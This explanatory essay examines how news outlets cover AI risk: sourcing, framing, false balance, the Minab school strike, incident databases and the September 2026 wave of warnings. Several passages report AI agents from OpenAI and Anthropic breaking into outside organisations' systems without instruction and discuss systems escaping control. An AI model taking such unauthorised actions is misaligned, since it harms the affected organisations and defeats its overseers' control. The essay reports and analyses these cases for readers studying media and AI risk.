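The two findings are compatible because who supplies the news is a separate question from how reporters write it up. Industry was just as prominent in the cautious sample, where 155 of the 208 articles quoted someone from a company and only eight quoted an activist. The tone was restrained but not hostile, since benefits outweighed costs in 46% of the articles and costs outweighed benefits in 37%. The choice of newspapers also affects the results, as the *Wall Street Journal* stressed benefits in 58% of its articles and the *Washington Post* in 29%.

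Coverage tends to be more favourable when reporters rely on sources with a stake in the product. Among articles that quoted only such sources, 71% stressed the product's benefits, compared with 46% of those that also quoted others and 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake. The choice of subject may explain some of this difference, since a reporter planning a friendly product story has less reason to call a critic. Even so, 21% of the articles that quoted only sources with a stake stressed costs, because the journalists added their own criticism.

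Much of the interpretation in AI news comes from journalists themselves. For *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025), coders identified who offered each interpretation of AI in 1,588 Swiss, German, British and American articles. Journalists accounted for 62.6%, business for 13.4%, scientists for 11.5% and politicians for 3.2%. So even when a company determines the topic of an AI story, the reporter may still supply most of the interpretation.

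Differences in method may explain part of the dispute over tone. Zai and colleagues analysed the articles using both human coders and software. The coders rated most passages about AI as progress favourable, while the software classified most as unfavourable, largely because it missed context. Anyone comparing a hand-coded study from 2018 with an automated one from 2025 could mistake the effect of the method for a change in the news.

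These studies mostly treat companies as a source of optimism, but frontier developers also publish warnings, as Anthropic did about its own models in July 2026. Reporters who rely heavily on industry can therefore end up covering warnings as well as missing them, though the company chooses how the warnings it publishes are framed.

### From the risk to the people involved

In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar distinguished two kinds of news report. Episodic reports follow a particular case, such as one family that cannot pay its heating bill, while thematic reports cover the wider problem, such as trends in poverty and cuts to benefits. Iyengar showed people television news reports of each kind and asked who was responsible for the problem. Viewers more often held poor people responsible after episodic reports on poverty, and more often pointed to government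 and social conditions after thematic ones. The effect varied by issue, and for unemployment the type of report made little difference.

A warning about future AI concerns harm that has not happened, so a reporter who wants an episode to cover has to find a related one, usually a resignation, a lawsuit or a boardroom fight. If Iyengar's results apply to these stories, viewers will ask whether Jacob Coxon is sincere, or whether Anthropic is a reckless employer, more readily than they will ask what a government should do. The results may not apply fully, since Iyengar studied problems that already existed. AI coverage also does not always focus on individuals. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* assigned responsibility for ethical problems with generative AI to society more often than to individuals.

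Coverage of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, shows how far a clash of personalities can dominate a story about AI. Musk contended that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had enriched themselves by betraying the company's founding mission, and OpenAI replied that he wanted to help his own struggling AI firm. Writing in *Sanders Introduces Bill to ‘Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs’ Via 50% Public Stake* (2026), a blog's collection of political articles, Andy Lee Roth complains that major American outlets covered the trial day by day as a "blockbuster" between "titans" and neglected the people whose futures the company's decisions would affect. The rivalry was real, and a trial needs two sides, but a story about which billionaire will win can easily leave out the public question of whether a company building frontier models should answer to a charitable mission.

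Fortune (2026) similarly argues that much of the public saw Altman's brief removal as OpenAI's chief executive in 2023 as an internal company matter. It gives this as one reason why earlier departures from AI companies caused less alarm than Coxon's. The argument is plausible but rests on the magazine's reading of events, and the article also names other causes, including the lack of public anger about data centres at the time.

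Writers interested in a person's motives can also come to suspect that a warning is marketing. West Coast Stat Views' *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026) quotes a June 2026 *New York Times* essay in which the computer scientist Cal Newport discussed a "scary-sounding" Anthropic report. The report argued that AI might be moving closer to designing its own successor. The blog recalls Newport's earlier suggestion that Anthropic deserved a Nobel Prize in marketing.

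The suspicion is reasonable because a company that calls its product dangerously capable is also calling it capable, which investors and customers will notice. But a company can also profit from a true warning, so its motive is a reason to look for outside evidence, not a substitute for it. When Columbia Journalism Review asked the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* about criticism of AI developers who sound the alarm, it pointed out that scientists who had built the atomic bomb founded the magazine to warn about nuclear weapons. The comparison is flawed because those scientists, unlike AI companies, were not selling what they warned about.

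Suspicion of marketing is less plausible when the warning comes from an employee who is leaving. In his resignation post, which public television quoted in a report carried by TPT, Coxon wrote "This is not a marketing stunt" and said that executives express more fear in private than in public. Reporters then examined his finances. A Fortune (2026) commentary credited him for surrendering his Anthropic shares, while Gizmodo noted that he had left before they vested. That detail helps readers judge how much the resignation cost him, but not whether anyone could control a system more capable than its makers.

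### A race between companies and a fight between parties

Competition is a large part of why companies build systems they describe as dangerous, so a report on a warning can hardly leave it out. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) strengthened the warning by asking why anyone was racing towards a technology that its own builders thought could destroy humanity, and described this as a question for lawmakers, investors and ordinary people.

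The same frame weakens a warning when it presents losing the race as the danger. Zai and colleagues used a coding scheme in which one negative economic position on AI is that a country risks falling behind its competitors. An article that takes this position may sound alarmed and still leave readers wanting faster development, which is the opposite of what most people who warn about frontier models are asking for.

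News coverage can also make the AI race look impossible to stop. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit of AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch paper *de Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. All three compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change and presented its arrival as unavoidable but its course as uncertain. Readers who believe that AI is both this dangerous and unavoidable may be frightened and see nothing to decide. Magalhães argues that this coverage served the technology companies' interests and that newspapers should have given more space to people who want to resist. Some AI development probably is hard to stop, and reporters who think so need to be able to write it, but it is a problem when an article treats every decision about speed and safeguards as already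 made.

Party politics can change the subject more completely. In September 2026 The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, called Coxon's message a "pitch" for government regulation, in an article about AI "hysteria". That was partly fair, since Coxon had called for international cooperation. The article also included a Fox News interview in which he warned that self-improving systems could become able to take over the world by the end of the decade. But a reader who distrusts regulation can reject the proposal and feel that this refutes the evidence too, even though someone could accept everything Coxon says about the danger and still oppose new laws.

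Allaham and colleagues found that American outlets on the left and right often raised different fears within the same category of risk. Misuse of AI appeared in 43.1% of right-wing outlets' articles on harms and 36.2% of left-wing outlets' articles. Misuse in the right-wing articles included officials making AI "woke" or using it to suppress conservative opinion, while in the left-wing articles it included far-right propaganda and false claims about voter fraud.

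Right-wing outlets framed AI failures more in terms of extinction and loss of control, while left-wing outlets focused more on crude safeguards and unreliable chatbots. This does not fit the idea that frontier risks are a left-wing concern. In the 27-country sample, Allaham and colleagues found that 9.1% of right-wing articles on harms discussed existential risks, compared with 6.8% of left-wing ones. These figures cover outlets before November 2024, and polls are the way to find out whether their audiences divide along the same lines.

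### Two opposed experts

Reporters often handle a disputed warning by quoting someone on each side. Even a brief exchange of this kind can leave the audience with little basis for judging the warning. In its article on Coxon's interviews, Gizmodo paired the journalist Taylor Lorenz's charge of "doomer posting" with Coxon's reply that people need only look at what the companies' chief executives say in public. Neither quote gave readers a reason to think that AI systems would or would not escape control. When both people quoted are scientists, the exchange carries more authority, and the audience may conclude that the field is evenly split.

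Reporters can mislead readers by giving opposing views equal space, a problem now usually called "false balance". *Balance as Bias* (2004), by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff, examined a random sample of 636 articles on global warming published between 1988 and 2002 in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural variation alone explains it, although climate scientists had by then largely agreed that humans contribute. Another 35% presented both views but emphasised the human contribution.

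The charge holds only if there is a consensus to misrepresent, and experts have none on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% put the chance of extinction or something comparably bad at 10% or more. By September 2026 Axios was reporting estimates of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more from leading researchers. A reporter would misrepresent this disagreement by quoting only people at the high end or only people who find the idea absurd.

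Still, pairing two opposed experts is a poor way to describe their disagreement. If one expert puts the chance of extinction at 10% and another at 1%, a broadcast will present them as a believer and a sceptic, although both think extinction is unlikely. They disagree about how small the probability is, and perhaps about how small it would have to be for companies to go ahead safely. A reporter could show this by asking each expert for a number, the reason for it and what evidence would change it. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* objects to a related habit of presenting only an AI utopia or an AI apocalypse and leaving out every outcome in between.

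Reporters can still create false balance on narrower claims that the evidence has settled. Anthropic has confirmed that its models entered the systems of three outside organisations in 2026, so a guest who calls such events science fiction should not get equal time on that point. The same goes for a guest who says that no serious researcher worries about extinction, or that all of them do. A newsroom can be strict about these facts and still give a fair hearing to people who disagree about what will happen next.

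### The strike on a school in Minab

AI is sometimes only one part of a much larger news story, and reporters then have to decide how much weight to give it. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 180, most of them children.

The US military was using the Maven Smart System, a targeting program from the software company Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also proposed which units could strike a target and how. Anthropic's Claude was part of the system, and The Decoder reported that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

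Within days, much of the coverage revolved around Claude's possible role, as Baker (2026) complained in the *Guardian* article *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*. The New York Times (2026) gave a more ordinary explanation on 11 March, reporting that the military had used outdated information. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door, but a fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. Futurism's account of the Times report centred on AI's possible role, even though the officials it cited called the bombing "human error" regardless of how the target was chosen.

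A second group of articles blamed people rather than AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributed its headline's claim to sources, and added that reviewers with old information would have had little reason to doubt the target. Baker argued that language models had nothing to do with the targeting and that human choices over many years were the cause. A column in the Philadelphia Inquirer, *AI error or not, Iran school bombing is a permanent stain* (2026), said that the debate about AI was distracting Americans from their country's responsibility.

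Later reporting suggested that blaming either AI or humans was too simple. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, described a 2019 analyst's note flagging changes at the site, which nobody saw, partly because military databases did not share data. In July three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In September Bloomberg, citing officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review, listed four contributing causes: flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) gave all four causes in the text but only AI in the headline.

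By October, news coverage was presenting the two explanations side by side as if they conflicted. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported that David Petraeus, a retired general, believed a human made the final decision, and that Bloomberg had found Maven recommended the school as a target. Both can be true, because a program can recommend a site based on an old record and an officer with minutes to decide can approve it.

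The claim about the outdated record has the strongest evidence. A preliminary military inquiry traced the strike to old target data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to several outlets that Just Security cites. The claims that Maven recommended the school and that reliance on AI contributed to the strike rest on unnamed officials and a review the public has not seen. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. It is unknown whether Claude had any part in selecting the building. In March, US Central Command declined to say whether AI had a role, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said he did "not know exactly" how the military had used Claude in the strike, according to Aliran. In July, more than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) found no final official account, and *Newsweek*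 reported that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

A public chatbot's answers are not a record of what a military installation of the model did. The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War* reported that Claude expressed regret about helping to select targets and could not keep the targets straight. Casting the chatbot as a remorseful participant adds no evidence about how the military used the model.

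The OECD counts indirect harm, so the Minab strike would qualify as an AI incident if Bloomberg's account is right, even with a person giving the order. The evidence did not support headlines that blamed a rogue chatbot, but those that cleared AI because a person approved the strike missed the danger that people check a machine's recommendations less carefully when many arrive quickly.

### The technology outages of November 2026

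Coverage of the outages that began on 11 November 2026 had the opposite problem, because it brought up AI with very little evidence that AI had caused anything. Within a week, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence service. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in the United States in 25 years.

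The Associated Press covered the failures together that month in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. The article reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages, and that Microsoft had ruled out AI as the cause of its outage. But it also described how AI can cause outages indirectly. AI models now find many security flaws in software, so organisations rush to install fixes before attackers can exploit the flaws, and a rushed fix can break the system it is meant to protect. The US director of national intelligence gave this as the cause of the NSA's outage.

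A senior official has described a chain of events leading from AI to one of the five failures. Outsiders can't readily check this account because the NSA publishes little about its networks. For the other four, the public evidence does not establish that AI played any part, but it doesn't rule out an indirect role either. A company can truthfully say that AI did not cause an outage without saying whether a rushed security fix did.

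In Iyengar's terms, the article presented several episodes as a theme. Thematic reporting usually helps an audience see causes beyond a single case, but this article linked the events mostly by their timing. Big organisations often have outages, and some will happen in the same week by chance. A reader who saw only the headline could easily conclude that AI had grounded the planes. The rush to repair flaws found by AI would have supported a narrower story that used the NSA as its example and left out the flight grounding.

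## How long coverage lasts, and what counts of incidents can show

A warning about AI may be reported without losing its meaning and still disappear from the news within days, as most stories do. *What Gets Media Attention and How Media Attention Evolves Over Time* (2017) used news from 196 countries to measure how long a topic stayed among the ten that a country's media covered most. Topics stayed for a single day in 69.3% of cases, and for 2.38 days on average. An AI story that disappears within days is therefore typical, and its quick disappearance doesn't show that the press takes AI less seriously than other subjects.

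Coverage fades partly because newer stories compete for limited space and partly because reporters run out of new facts. For example, reporters who had summarised Anthropic's post about the July 2026 intrusions had little other evidence to report the next day.

A worse event does not necessarily hold attention longer. *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention* (2016) tracked how often people viewed Wikipedia articles about aircraft crashes. After an early peak, views fell exponentially, and how fast they fell was unrelated to the number of deaths. These views reflect readers' choices rather than editors', but they give editors little reason to keep covering a story because it was deadly.

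### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs gave the best-known account of this pattern in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), which divides public attention to a problem into five stages. In the pre-problem stage, the problem is already serious and some experts are alarmed, but most people have not noticed it. A dramatic event then brings "alarmed discovery" and enthusiasm for solving the problem quickly. In the third stage, people realise that a solution would be expensive and that some of them would have to give up benefits. Interest then declines as people feel discouraged, threatened or bored. In the post-problem stage, the issue gets only occasional attention, though the agencies and programmes that governments created earlier often survive.

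Downs expected only some problems to follow this path, most likely those that harm a minority of people, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are not exciting in themselves. Frontier AI fits the second condition well, because many people find the products useful and companies earn a lot from them. It fits the first only for now, because a catastrophe could harm everyone. Until one happens, most people have no personal experience of the danger to keep them interested.

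Later research supports parts of the cycle. Political scientists who compared public concern with changes in how the US government was organised found that agencies were usually most active during the peak of concern or just after it. A short burst of attention can therefore have lasting effects, so fading coverage doesn't prove that a warning failed. Critics say Downs proposed too many stages and neglected how one issue can raise or suppress attention to another.

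### Media storms

A few stories last much longer than a day or two. The political scientists Amber Boydstun, Anne Hardy and Stefaan Walgrave (2014) studied surges in coverage, which they called media storms, in the *New York Times* and the Belgian newspaper *De Standaard*. To qualify as a storm, coverage of an item has to rise suddenly by at least 150%, reach about a fifth of the paper's front-page coverage and stay high for at least a week. A true storm also has to appear in several outlets. The *New York Times* storms lasted 16 days on average.

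How often media storms occur depends on what researchers count. Boydstun and three other researchers found 44, about two a year, in twenty years of American news about six policy issues, including gun control and immigration. *When it Rains, it Pours* (Litterer, Jurgens and Card, 2023) grouped similar articles on any subject and found 98 in nearly two years, about one a week.

Coverage of an issue ordinarily barely changes for long periods and then jumps briefly, but during a media storm it changes more gradually once it has reached a high level. Litterer and colleagues found that the median storm peaked after four and a half days, although the most common peak day was the first. Coverage then declined steadily until about the tenth day and more slowly after that. Walgrave, Vliegenthart and colleagues (2017), in *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, found that an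 extra news story had a stronger effect on congressional attention during a storm than at other times.

Boydstun attributes media storms to a combination of two kinds of reporting. Reporters rush to a sudden event, then stay to investigate. After they rushed to cover Hurricane Katrina in 2005, their investigations led to stories about housing inequality and the failings of the federal emergency agency. A hazard that a company finds in its own tests can easily produce the rush, but it is difficult for reporters to investigate when the evidence stays inside the company.

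In *Catching Fire in the News* (2026), which UC Davis introduces in *What Is a Media Storm?*, Boydstun, Jill Laufer, Dallas Card and Noah Smith argue that an event becomes a media storm only if it is highly newsworthy, connects with something people already care about, and has both free space in the news and amplification by politicians, celebrities or social media. They compared 43 storms with similar events that never became storms. In June 2023, for example, the loss of the Titan submersible with five people aboard became a storm, while the sinking of a migrant boat off Greece a few days earlier, which killed hundreds, did not. The researchers rated the conditions after they knew which events had become storms, so the ratings may partly reflect the outcome, but the comparison is still good evidence that the scale of harm doesn't determine the scale of coverage.

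Coverage can also rise and fall while the problem continues. The *New York Times* published about 100 articles a year on police use of deadly force in the decade before 2014. It published 705 in 2014, after an officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, and 1,525 in 2020, the year an officer murdered George Floyd. Between those two years, coverage fell back to its earlier level. Available tallies suggest that more than 1,000 people died in encounters with the police in every year of this period.

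### A half-life for news

Researchers often summarise fading with a half-life, which is the time it takes for daily coverage to fall by half. If a story gets C₀ articles on its peak day and has a half-life of h days, the number of articles t days later is:

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

If daily coverage of a hypothetical AI incident peaks at 80 articles and has a half-life of two days, it falls to 10 articles after six days. Doubling the peak to 160 articles would delay the fall to 10 by only two days, while doubling the half-life to four days would delay it by six. An advocate who wants a warning to stay in the news would therefore gain more from a steady supply of new evidence than from more coverage on the first day.

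*The Half-Life of a Tweet* (2023) describes another common definition, the time until half of all articles about an event have appeared. The two definitions give the same result if coverage starts at its peak and follows the formula exactly. They differ if coverage builds slowly, as it does before a verdict, or if a few articles keep appearing for months.

Coverage often has a long tail. *Dynamics of Media Attention* (2014) found that news attention falls very fast at first and much more slowly later, so a single half-life describes it poorly. *Hurricanes and hashtags* (2020) measured online attention to hurricanes and fitted two half-lives. The shorter one averaged 1.3 days for hashtags, and the longer one was weeks for some storms. A political fight over recovery money kept one hurricane in the news long after the storm had passed.

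The table compares the invented incident with a version that has the same peak but fades at two speeds. In the second version, 72 of the 80 articles belong to a fast part with a half-life of 1.5 days, and the other eight to a slow part with a half-life of 21 days.

| Days after the peak | One half-life (articles a day) | Two half-lives (articles a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 40 | 36 |
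| 4 | 20 | 18 |
| 6 | 10 | 11 |
| 14 | 0.6 | 5 |
| 21 | 0.1 | 4 |

The two versions of the story are hard to tell apart in the first week, but after three weeks one has vanished and the other still gets four articles a day. Showing that an AI warning has faded therefore takes at least several weeks of data. There appears to be no published half-life for coverage of AI incidents.

### What the incident databases show about attention

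*Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) uses software to group news reports by topic. The reports come from the AI Incident Database, one of the two main public lists of AI incidents. The analysis, which business students at George Washington University wrote for the database's blog, shows which topics were prominent in which years, but not when interest in a particular incident peaked.

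Reports were sparse in 2015 and 2016, when the main subjects were racist and sexist results from search algorithms, robots and self-driving cars. Coverage of robots declined after 2018. Reporters turned to algorithms with wider social effects, such as predictive policing, and in 2023 to ChatGPT and other generative AI. Self-driving cars were prominent throughout. The shift towards newer technologies partly fits Downs, but the robots may also have mattered less because they affected few people. The database took in fewer reports in 2022, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a limitation in data collection rather than a real decline.

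The OECD's monitor is even less suited to measuring how long a story lasts. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the software adds articles to an entry for only four days after an event and is likely to record later ones as a separate event. If coverage followed the hypothetical two-day half-life, a quarter of the articles would appear after the four days. The median media storm would not even have peaked by then. A long-running story can therefore look like several short ones, which raises the count of incidents and hides how long coverage lasted.

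The monitor is better at showing how each subject's share of coverage changes. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, published in February 2026, sorts the reports into 14 themes, among them synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes make up a growing share of coverage, some come and go, and some make up a shrinking share. A theme's share can shrink even while the number of stories about it grows.

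### More harm, more use or more reporting

Both lists have grown quickly. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's HAI institute, gives 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD monitor's monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026. But that month the OECD reported that incidents had remained a stable share of all AI-related events in the news, and by December its website described that share as falling.

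Both databases draw mainly on news reports, so more coverage produces more recorded incidents. People who worry about AI often cite such counts as evidence that it is becoming more dangerous, but that argument can become circular, because higher counts then seem to justify more coverage. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, said in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) that the rise partly reflects greater media scrutiny. Atherton added that journalists cover only some incidents, and people submit only some of those to the database.

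News reports collected by an incident database can quickly become the basis for more news. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database's blog stated that "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that four days later the *Guardian* ran an article headlined "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". The "study" was an informal blog post about incidents that had mostly come from the news. The database's next roundup mentioned the article and also acknowledged that prominent news subjects show up in the incidents it collects.

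The OECD's monitor counts warnings as hazards, so they can add to its figures even when nothing has happened. In early December 2026, five of its nine newest entries were statements about what AI might do, from British, Swiss, Greek and American officials and from Elon Musk. Another concerned the $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books that Anthropic had agreed to in 2025.

The number of recorded incidents equals the amount of AI use multiplied by the rate at which that use causes harm and the share of the harm that gets reported. The following figures, also invented, show how different changes can produce the same count.

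| | Uses (millions) | Harms per million uses | Harms | Share reported | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 2% | 40 |
| Second year, more reporting | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| Second year, more use | 250 | 20 | 5,000 | 2% | 100 |
| Second year, more harm per use | 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 2% | 100 |
| Second year, safer but with more use and reporting | 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |

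Recorded incidents rise by 150% in every version of the second year. If only reporting has changed, nobody is worse off. In the last row, each use has become half as dangerous.

Mengesha and colleagues found a pattern similar to the last row in real data. They studied how often chatbots encouraged Americans to harm themselves, or failed to discourage them. The OECD monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after they removed duplicates and general stories, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Using OpenAI's figures and other sources, they estimated that harmful conversations had risen from 2.4 million to 4 million, while conversations in which people sought help with thoughts of self-harm had risen from 4 million to 12 million. By these estimates, the harmful share fell from 60% to about a third.

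The entries rose almost tenfold, the estimated harm rose by a factor of about 1.7, and the estimated risk in each conversation fell. These estimates are rough because they assume that what OpenAI disclosed about ChatGPT also holds for other chatbots, including companion apps popular with teenagers, and because they count bad replies rather than injuries. Mengesha and colleagues concluded that use was growing while each use became safer, but they gave this conclusion a probability of only about 59%.

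Reporting can also make a risk look smaller than it is. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that public attention inflates the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database, but that journalists lose interest in incidents as they become routine, and that this second effect is probably much larger. Booth reports that recorded incidents of discrimination and AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025. AI systems may have improved, or journalists may have stopped covering such incidents because they had become familiar.

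### Data that could separate the causes

To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a measure of harm that doesn't depend on the news, and a measure of use. Both exist for self-driving cars in California, where companies that test them on public roads must report every collision within ten days and their total distance driven every year. Abraham and colleagues compared the collision reports with the incidents in the AI Incident Database from 2019 to early 2025. The correlation was only 0.123, where 1 would be perfect, and allowing for delays in reporting barely raised it.

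News reports tend to leave out minor collisions, so the totals were unlikely to match. But if news counts tracked the overall risk, the two series should have risen and fallen together. Between late 2020 and late 2024, the number of incidents in the database was flat, while the number per million miles fell slightly, though the decline was small enough that it could be chance.

Most other uses of AI have no such records. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that AI incident databases lack the investigators that aviation has. Abraham and colleagues had to estimate the use of deepfake tools from how many people had bookmarked them on GitHub, a site for sharing software. Bookmarks are a poor guide to how many people use the tools for fraud. Platforms could publish usage figures, and regulators could release totals from the serious incident reports they receive, without naming companies.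 For common harms such as scams, researchers could ask a random sample of people the same questions every year. The US government surveys households about crime in a similar way because many victims never go to the police.

Counts of hazards in frontier models need a different denominator, the number and kind of tests. Anthropic's search of its own tests found about one intrusion for every 47,000 runs. If an outside evaluator ran the same tests on each new model and published every result, a rise in measured misbehaviour could not come from reporters paying more attention or from a company searching harder. The results would still be only weak evidence about the catastrophes that many warnings describe, because a model could pass every test for years before it became capable of causing one.

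## September 2026, when warnings about AI led the news

On Monday 14 September 2026, ABC, CBS and NBC all opened their evening newscasts with warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Those broadcasts, and the three weeks of coverage around them, are evidence that mainstream outlets do not ignore such warnings.

### From a resignation to the evening newscasts

The story began over the summer with OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures about the July break-ins. By the end of August it had reached national television. *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* (2026), aired on 31 August by the American public broadcaster PBS News, reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had hacked another company without anyone telling them to. Anthropic and Meta had seen similar behaviour.

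On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, and of "gambling with our lives".

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that Coxon's argument was narrower than most headlines suggested. Coxon said the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, not that it was fake. He said researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make such a decision alone.

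The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), replied publicly that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one.

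*An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that the *Wall Street Journal* covered the resignation within hours and that Coxon's post had 104 million views by the following day. X counts a view whenever a post appears on a screen, so many fewer people will have read it. Coxon then gave interviews to CNN and CBS, and National Public Radio (NPR) ran another on 10 September, *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (Pierre, Detrow and Jarenwattananon, 2026).

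Then the heads of the companies joined in. Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that the leading AI companies should slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk also called for a slower pace. President Trump rejected the calls for more oversight. On 14 September, ABC, NBC and CBS all led their evening newscasts with AI. In one week of April 2026, those newscasts averaged 8.4 million, 6.4 million and 3.8 million viewers respectively, according to NBC figures reported by The Washington Times (2026). If September's audiences were similar, nearly 19 million people were watching, or about one American in eighteen.

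On 17 September OpenAI announced six further cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models, and Coxon appeared on public television that evening in PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026). Altman attended a United Nations Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September. On 29 September Trump met AI executives at a White House summit, which ended without an announcement of new regulation.

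By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. In a post on his website on 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies.

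### The same day in different outlets

Outlets disagreed about what the story was, and 14 September is the best day to compare them. The evidence on television coverage comes from two partisan sources, each of which selected material to make a case. Bonilla, who described the three network newscasts, writes for the conservative NewsBusters. *Fox News: Who Cares if AI Kills Us All!* (Decoding Fox News, 2026), which summarised 20 hours of Fox programmes from that week, is openly hostile to the network.

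Other outlets' own pages are better evidence. PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026) presents that evening's discussion on public television. Veiga's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* is an explainer for the Associated Press, and The Week's *Evening Review* (2026) is a daily news digest. Two opinion columns also appeared that day. Lennard's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) ran in The Intercept, a left-wing American site, and Ball's *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) ran in the British weekly The New World.

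| Outlet, 14 September | Placement | What the story was about |
|---|---|---|
| ABC and NBC | Top of the evening newscast | A threat to humanity, presented with alarm |
| CBS | Top of the evening newscast | The same threat, presented more evenly |
| PBS | Evening discussion with the writer Stephen Witt | Trump's rejection of oversight after Amodei's essay |
| Associated Press | Explainer for client news sites | The return of an old debate about human control |
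| Fox News | Opinion programmes | The motives of the companies and of Coxon |
| The Week | First item, ahead of Iran | Whether AI will end humanity, and what Congress might do |
| The Intercept | Opinion column | A distraction from harms that already exist |
| The New World | Opinion column | Why insiders are unreliable judges of AI |

The contrast between CBS and its rivals may be partly due to Bonilla, who disliked the other two networks' coverage and praised CBS for letting viewers decide. CBS had been less restrained a few days earlier, when it published its own interview under the title *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*. The summary quoted Coxon comparing AI development to the film *Terminator*. In late September CBS took a more questioning approach in *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?*, for which David Pogue asked experts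 whether to take the warnings seriously.

Outlets seemed to agree partly because they shared copy. A television station in Nevada ran Veiga's explainer for the Associated Press, and PBS News' website carried *What to know about recent dire AI predictions and calls for safeguards* (2026), which had an almost identical summary. One wire story can look like independent interest from dozens of newsrooms. The wire version was also calmer than the opening of the newscasts, because Veiga told readers that the argument had been going on for years.

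On Fox News, Jesse Watters told viewers that AI companies were siding with the Democrats because Congress might change hands. He called Coxon a "suspicious whistleblower" who had appeared just before an enormous stock market listing, and linked him to Barack Obama. Four days earlier, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, had written in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that people calling Coxon a Democratic operative had no real evidence. Marcus had no reason to protect Coxon's message, which he attacked in the same article.

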